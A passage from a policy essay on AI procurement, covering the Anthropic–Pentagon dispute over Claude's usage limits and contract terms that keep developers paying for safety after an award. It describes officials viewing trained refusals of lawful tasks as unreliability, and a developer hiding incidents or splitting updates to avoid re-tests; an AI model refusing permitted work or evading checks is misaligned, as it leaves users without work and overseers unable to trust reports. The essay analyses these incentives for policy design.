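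Even without that evidence, a developer that expects officials to repeat the threat should consider its size. Suppose Cedar bans one lawful use of its model, and the trust this earns from staff and other customers is worth $40 million a year. Cedar's annual profit includes $20 million from direct sales to the department, $30 million from contractors that use its model in defence work, and $300 million from civilian agencies and those contractors' other business.

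If the department declines to buy, Cedar loses $20 million and keeps the ban. If the department also excludes Cedar from its supply chain, the loss rises to $50 million and Cedar does better to drop the ban. If the government penalises unrelated business too, the loss is $350 million. A court might block that last penalty, but losing the unrelated business for 27 days would still cost Cedar about $22 million. With the $20 million in lost direct sales, the first-year loss would be about $42 million, slightly more than the ban is worth. So an unlawful penalty can change a developer's decision even if it is confident of winning in court.

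### Safeguards, reliability and public criticism

Anthropic's supporters say the government punished the company for its safeguards, while the government says it removed an unreliable supplier. The two descriptions overlap because a commander who needs an answer sees a refusal as a software failure, even if the developer intended it as a safeguard.

The government's strongest point is that Anthropic had announced which tasks it didn't want Claude to do. Any model might fail unexpectedly, but it is reasonable to expect a developer to train its next model in line with its stated views. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A military unit under attack can't wait for a company to return a call. The department also had reason to worry that a subcontractor could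 build Claude into a weapons system without the commander knowing. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, made a similar argument about reliability in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Lin answered that the department's actions didn't fit its stated fear. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael was still negotiating after calling the company a threat, and officials later discussed using Mythos. This is persuasive against the claim that officials feared sabotage, because they wouldn't want software from a company they expected to sabotage it. It is less persuasive against the more modest claim that they feared refusals, because an official can want Claude and still worry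 about what it will decline to do.

Declining to buy Claude, or barring it from weapons systems and military planning tools, fits a concern about reliability in combat. That concern does not explain why the government also tried to end Claude's use at the Office of Personnel Management and in contractors' payroll departments, where a refusal by Claude would not endanger a soldier. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, fits those measures better.

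The record therefore supports a different explanation for each of the government's actions. The two usage limits started the dispute and were enough for Anthropic to lose the contract. A real concern about refusals can explain the exclusion from defence work, though there was little evidence of past trouble. Public criticism probably helped turn the dispute into a government-wide ban, although the D.C. Circuit's majority did not accept that criticism played any part in the exclusion the court reviewed.

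The risk of exclusion came from usage limits and trained refusals, which an official who dislikes them might already mark down in a ranked competition. No official objected to Anthropic's testing before release or its protection against theft, and the department had relied on its own tests and vetting when it cleared the company.

But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could extend that risk to other companies. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, nearly every developer manipulates its models, including OpenAI, which kept control of its safety systems in its own defence agreement. The department would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough, but after this ruling courts may not examine those findings closely. A developer that can't rely on its good intentions for protection has a reason to stay on good terms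 with officials, and the easiest way to do that may be to raise fewer objections.

In his emails, Amodei told the department where Anthropic thought Claude would fail. The department can use such warnings, and its 2025 prototype agreements included some risk forecasting alongside the main work of putting AI to use. If they can later support a finding that the supplier is hostile, developers have a reason to keep their warnings vague or withhold them, which could make the department's own systems less safe.

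The department could deal with unreliable refusals without creating that incentive. It controls when a new version of a model goes into use, so it could keep a tested version running while it tries each replacement on realistic missions and counts the refusals. It could also keep a second supplier ready for tasks the first won't perform. An official who isn't negotiating the contract should judge whether any remaining risk justifies an exclusion, as the department's regulations were meant to ensure. Any exclusion should cover only the systems where a refusal could do harm, so that a developer that restricts one use of its model could still compete for other work.

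## Keeping safety paid for after the award

Cedar can win the labour ministry's contract on safety and then move its safety researchers to other work. By next spring, the ministry's caseworkers will be using a newer model than the one the evaluators tested. If the ministry wants to keep getting the safety it paid for, the contract has to keep rewarding it after signing.

### Promises, re-tests and incident reports

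The ministry can start by writing Cedar's claims into the contract. If Cedar scored well partly because it said 40 people test its models for misuse, the contract can require 40 testers. But Cedar could keep them on and give them little to do, so it's usually better to have Cedar promise results, such as a limit on how often the product takes a forbidden action in tests. Promises about staff and practices still make sense for work that tests can't measure, such as protection against theft. Bidders also have less reason to exaggerate if the call for offers warns them that their claims will become contract terms. In the US, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach that matters to payment can owe three times the government's loss.

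The ministry also needs to re-test each major update, and the contract has to allow for chance variation in the results. Suppose Cedar's product took a forbidden action in 3% of test runs when it won. If every update must score 3% or lower, a new version that is equally safe will fail about half the time. With 900 runs and a limit of 4%, an equally safe version fails about 4% of the time, and a version whose true rate has risen to 5% fails about 90% of the time. The ministry would keep using the old version until the new one passed, but urgent security fixes would have a faster route. It should also re-test on fixed dates, because a developer could split one big change into several small ones that don't trigger a re-test.

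A duty to report incidents works only if both sides know what counts as an incident. NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that ambiguous reporting rules caused delays after Boeing's troubled crewed flight in 2024. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. An AI contract could list the events a developer must report, such as unauthorised access to outside systems or theft of model weights, and set a deadline in hours.

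Reporting an incident must also leave the developer better off than hiding it. If Cedar loses $1 million for an incident it reports and $5 million for one it hides and the ministry later discovers, its expected loss is lower from hiding whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Cutting the penalty for a reported incident to $250,000 lowers that threshold to 5%.

### The Energy Department's fee reductions

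The US Department of Energy hires companies to run its nuclear laboratories and waste sites. It generally reimburses their costs and pays a fee on top, which a contract clause lets it reduce after a safety failure. The Federal Register (1999) describes the original clause as a way to stop other performance goals from compromising safety. The current version, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), sorts failures into three degrees of severity.

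| Degree | Share of the period's fee lost | Example involving safety | Example involving secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26–100% | A breach that causes, or could be expected to cause, serious injury or death | Not promptly reporting the loss of Top Secret nuclear data |
| Second | 11–26% | Not following the approved safety plan | Not promptly reporting the loss of Secret nuclear data |
| Third | Up to 11% | Not notifying the department of an event when the contract requires it | Not promptly reporting a suspected breach of the rules |

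The contracting officer can set the reduction without the company's agreement. The officer must consider mitigating factors, including whether the company found the problem itself, which can bring the reduction below the usual range. The clause sets a much heavier penalty for failing to report lost secrets than for failing to report a safety event. For AI, the heavier penalty would suit both failures, because an unreported safety incident may affect every customer using the same model.

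The department made its largest known use of this power after a drum of plutonium waste from the Los Alamos laboratory burst in an underground store in New Mexico in 2014. According to *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (Los Angeles Times, 2015), the department found a first-degree failure and paid the laboratory's contractor $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million. It also cut the contract's potential length by two years, according to an official announcement reposted by CBRNE Central.

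Nuclear Waste Partnership, the company that ran the store, lost much less through direct reductions. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2016) lists a cut of $356,438 for a truck fire earlier that month and another of $561,266 after the radioactive release. Because of these cuts, the department proposed no civil penalties for the company's worker-safety violations. *DOE Imposes Maximum Possible Fee Reduction for WIPP Fire* (Nartker, 2014) had initially put the first cut at about $2 million, half of which the company could recover by fixing the problems.

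But the company missed out on about $7.6 million in all, or 93% of the fee available that year. The two listed cuts account for only about 12% of that $7.6 million. Most of the rest was apparently fee the company never earned.

The department still uses the power. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP prime gets $890K fee deduction after workplace accident results in amputation* (2022) reports that the department cut the same company's fee by about $890,000 after a worker lost parts of two fingers in 2021. These cases show that a government will take substantial sums from a contractor after an accident, but not whether the threat prevents accidents, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

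In ordinary years, contractors collect most of the fee. The Department of Energy paid one contractor at its Hanford site $26.3 million of an available $29.1 million for part of fiscal year 2025, which is about 90%, although the department gives 94%. The contractor that runs the Livermore laboratory earned about 91% of its award fee that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. High payments may reflect good work, but officials can also award them out of habit. Government Executive's *Payouts to NASA contractors questioned* (2007) reports that NASA's award fees averaged 90% of the maximum, and that GAO found officials had failed to tie them to results.

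### The Space Shuttle contract

NASA tried to reward safety, punctuality and savings in a single contract. From October 1996 it paid United Space Alliance, a company owned by two aerospace firms, to prepare the Space Shuttle for launch and run much of its operation. By 2003 the contract was worth $12.8 billion.

On paper, the contract put safety first. The Congressional Budget Office (2003) explains that the company could earn a fee for cutting costs only if it exceeded expectations for safety. If NASA found the company responsible for the loss of an orbiter or a life, the company would lose all its fees for that six-month period. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) adds that the company had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees. The company kept 35% of any savings, and NASA kept the rest.

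According to *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), an appendix by a working group of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the fees could total about $900 million, roughly 10% of the contract's target value. The largest part was a half-yearly award fee based on a weighted score. Operational safety counted for 20% of the score, quality for 20%, and management, including cost control, for 25%. A total score below 61 earned no award fee.

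That minimum applied to the overall score, so good marks in one area could offset bad ones in another. In 2000 the official responsible for vehicle engineering gave the company 60, partly because it had missed corrosion while inspecting the orbiter Columbia. Under a separate contract, that mark would have earned no award fee. But vehicle engineering counted for only 22% of the overall score, so the evaluation board recommended a 79 and the company earned more than $21 million. Over the first six years, officials gave 24 ratings below 80, but the final score never fell below 80. Delays cost the company money more directly. It once lost $1 million because a launch was 24 hours late.

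Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the external fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Lockheed Martin had made the tank under another contract, which had no specific penalty clause for a catastrophic loss. During negotiations, the company had asked for considerably higher fees to accept one, and NASA decided the clause wasn't worth the cost.

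The investigators did not blame the accident on the fees. The working group wrote that it was "extremely difficult" to connect the contract's structure to the accident, although combining so much work in one contract may have given the company conflicting priorities. In its main report, which takes precedence over the appendix, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was more concerned about the contract's effects on NASA. Safety responsibilities moved to the company, experienced engineers changed jobs, and NASA came to rely on the company to find and resolve problems. These and other changes in the mid-1990s left an already troubled safety system "simultaneously weaker and more complex". In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board also said that safety staff's dependence on the Shuttle programme for funding limited their ability to oversee it.

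NASA's Office of Inspector General later examined whether the fees had encouraged safe operations. The contract had more than six years of scores and payments, but the office was "unable to reach a conclusion" (*Audit of Incentive/Award Fee Structure Under the Space Flight Operations Contract*, 2004).

An agency buying AI could attach a separate payment to each safety duty, so that punctual delivery can't make up for a failed safety test. It also needs enough expert staff of its own to know when a developer has failed. The budget for those staff shouldn't depend on the officials who want the system running soon.

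### How AI services differ

An AI developer paid a fixed price gains more by cutting safety work than these contractors did. When the Energy Department reimburses a contractor's costs, the government gets most of the savings from cutting safety work. United Space Alliance kept 35 cents of each dollar it saved. A developer paid a fixed amount, as under the Defense Department's 2025 prototype agreements, keeps everything it saves.

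AI failures are also harder to detect. A burst drum sets off alarms at a site the government owns, but a criminal might use a model from anywhere, through another customer's account, without the ministry ever hearing about it. Even when investigators trace the harm to a model, they may not be able to tell whether the developer's cuts made any difference. Payments for AI safety therefore have to depend mainly on tests, inspections and reporting.

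Existing rules may not cover the people most at risk. Courthouse News' *Risk Safety, Have Govt Contract Fees Reduced* describes a rule that lets the Defense Department reduce or deny award fees when a contractor endangers the health or safety of government personnel. That rule might not apply if someone used a poorly guarded model to attack a hospital.

### A tenth of the payment at risk

Suppose the ministry pays Cedar $200 million over two years but holds back 10%, or $20 million, until Cedar has met its safety terms. If Cedar cares only about money, it will cut its safety work once the saving exceeds

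chance of detection × chance that officials impose the penalty × amount at risk.

The table gives this break-even saving in millions of dollars. The last column covers the case where Cedar also loses a 50% chance of earning $40 million in profit on the next contract if a breach is detected, which adds an expected $20 million to the penalty.

| Chance of detecting the breach | Officials always impose the penalty | Officials impose it half the time | Always impose it, and Cedar loses its chance at the next contract |
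|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 36 |

Holding back $20 million is enough to protect modest safety work. When two equal developers competed on safety alone for a $40 million profit, each spent about $1.3 million on safety. If keeping up that work after the award costs the same amount again, a chance of about 6% of being caught and losing the $20 million is enough to deter Cedar from dropping it.

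The penalty is a much weaker deterrent against releasing a model early. In the earlier example, each day of delay cost a developer with annual sales of $10 billion about $2.7 million in profit. If that developer could release a model eight days sooner by skipping safety work, it would gain more than $20 million, so it would skip the work even if it was certain to be caught. For a developer with annual sales of $50 billion, two days would be enough.

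Some breaches are also harder to detect than others. The re-test described above catches a clear decline about 90% of the time, but weaker protection against theft might be detected only 10% of the time. If Cedar could save $6 million by neglecting that protection, the ministry would need to put $60 million of Cedar's money at risk to deter it, nearly a third of the contract. It could instead send inspectors often enough to raise the chance of detection above 30%, which would probably cost far less.

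Larger penalties can also lead to higher bids. If Cedar has a 4% chance of failing the re-test through no fault of its own and losing the $20 million, that risk costs it $800,000 on average. It will probably raise its bid to cover that, much as Lockheed Martin asked for higher fees. A second test before any deduction would reduce the risk. The ministry should also keep some of the money until a few months after the contract ends. If it pays everything after the last scheduled test, Cedar could cut its safety work the next day without losing any of the payment.

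### Suspending the model and reopening the ranking

The ministry can also stop using a model that fails, but this may hurt it more than the developer. Cedar earns about $274,000 a day from the contract. If a day without the model costs the ministry $1 million in overtime and late payments, Cedar can guess that any suspension will be short. The threat is more believable if the ministry has a second supplier ready or can return to the last version that passed. The ministry can also turn off only the function that failed. US agencies can go further and suspend a company from new federal contracts while they investigate misconduct such as fraud, but doing so over one failed re-test would be disproportionate.

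Officials must decide that the developer has failed before they can suspend the contract or cut payments. If the ministry reopens the ranking at set dates, a developer that reduces its safety work can lose business without anyone proving a breach.

In the baseline competition for $200 million, one more point of safety was worth $5.64 million before the award and nothing afterwards. If the ministry instead holds four half-yearly rankings for $50 million each, a point is worth $1.41 million in each. An improvement that lasts for all four is still worth $5.64 million, but the first winner now stands to lose about $4.2 million over the remaining three if its safety drops by a point.

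That figure assumes the ministry can switch easily. If the winner's installed software gives it an advantage equal to 20 points of safety, the loss falls to about $1.6 million. Moving part of the work between suppliers at each date would be less disruptive than replacing one entirely. The Energy Department did something similar when it brought the next competition closer by shortening the Los Alamos contract.

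The ministry should put the dates in the original contract. This matters especially for prototypes, because US law lets the Defense Department give a successful prototype developer a production contract without further competition if it chose the original participants competitively. A developer could therefore go from a $2 million trial to a much larger contract without anyone ranking it on safety.

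### Who can check the award

All these terms assume that the ministry made the award properly. The table shows who can check whether it did, and how their powers change with the form of the award.

| Who checks | Ranked competition | Other transaction agreement | Classified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing bidders, through a debriefing | Their own weaknesses, the winner's price and overall rating, and any ranking | Often only what the agency chooses to explain | Less detail, and only for people with clearance |
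| GAO, through a bid protest | Whether the agency followed its criteria and judged reasonably | Mainly whether the agency was entitled to use this form | Possible for cleared lawyers, with little made public |
| Courts | Much the same questions, with power to block the award | Judges disagree about which cases they can hear | Possible, but largely under seal |
| Auditors | Records and payments, usually afterwards | Often the same, if the agreement gives them access | Cleared auditors, whose reports may stay secret |
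| Legislators | Hearings, demands for documents and control of funding | The same | Mostly committees that handle secret programmes |

A debriefing is a meeting or letter in which the agency explains the result to a bidder. If Birch loses to Cedar, it can learn that evaluators found its safeguards weak, but it won't get a point-by-point comparison with Cedar's offer. It can then decide whether to protest to GAO or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims.

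Both check whether the agency followed its published criteria and had reasonable grounds for its judgment, but neither will re-score the two models on safety. If the agency never made safety a criterion, Birch has little basis to complain that officials ignored it. Only a company with a direct economic stake in the award can protest, so a safety group can't, even if it has better evidence than any bidder.

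The agency also has a lot of freedom in how it responds to a protest. After a protest halted the award of a contract to run a US nuclear site, the engineering firm Bechtel objected that the agency's corrective plan was too vague. ENR reports that GAO called the objection premature and said an agency need not address every issue in a protest. GAO did not release the details of the original protest, but protests can make useful information public, as they did with the prices in NASA's 2014 crew competition.

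Auditors and legislators can investigate a contract even if no losing bidder complains. They can also compare many awards, which is how GAO found that NASA's fees had little to do with results. But they usually step in after the agency has spent much of the money, and they rarely change who holds the contract.

Under an other transaction agreement, a losing developer may get no detailed debriefing, and GAO usually won't review the officials' choice. The courts are less predictable. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims declined to hear SpaceX's challenge to Air Force rocket-development agreements because it did not consider them procurement. Other judges on the same court have since heard challenges to prototype agreements meant to lead to a purchase. Most defence prototype agreements above $5 million must still let GAO's auditors examine the records.

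Secrecy limits who can check an award. Developers without clearance may not know a competition took place, and those with clearance can't tell the public what they learned. An agency could have an independent official with clearance review the scores. It could also publish how much weight safety had, even if the tests stay secret.

Almost none of these checks stops an agency from dropping safety terms once the contract is running. GAO and the courts generally treat changes to a signed contract as a matter between the agency and the contractor, unless a change is so large that it amounts to a new purchase. If the ministry quietly dropped Cedar's re-tests in exchange for a discount, Birch would probably have no grounds for a protest, even if Cedar had won because of those re-tests. The ministry could make this harder by publishing every change to the safety terms, with the reason and the name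 of the official who approved it.
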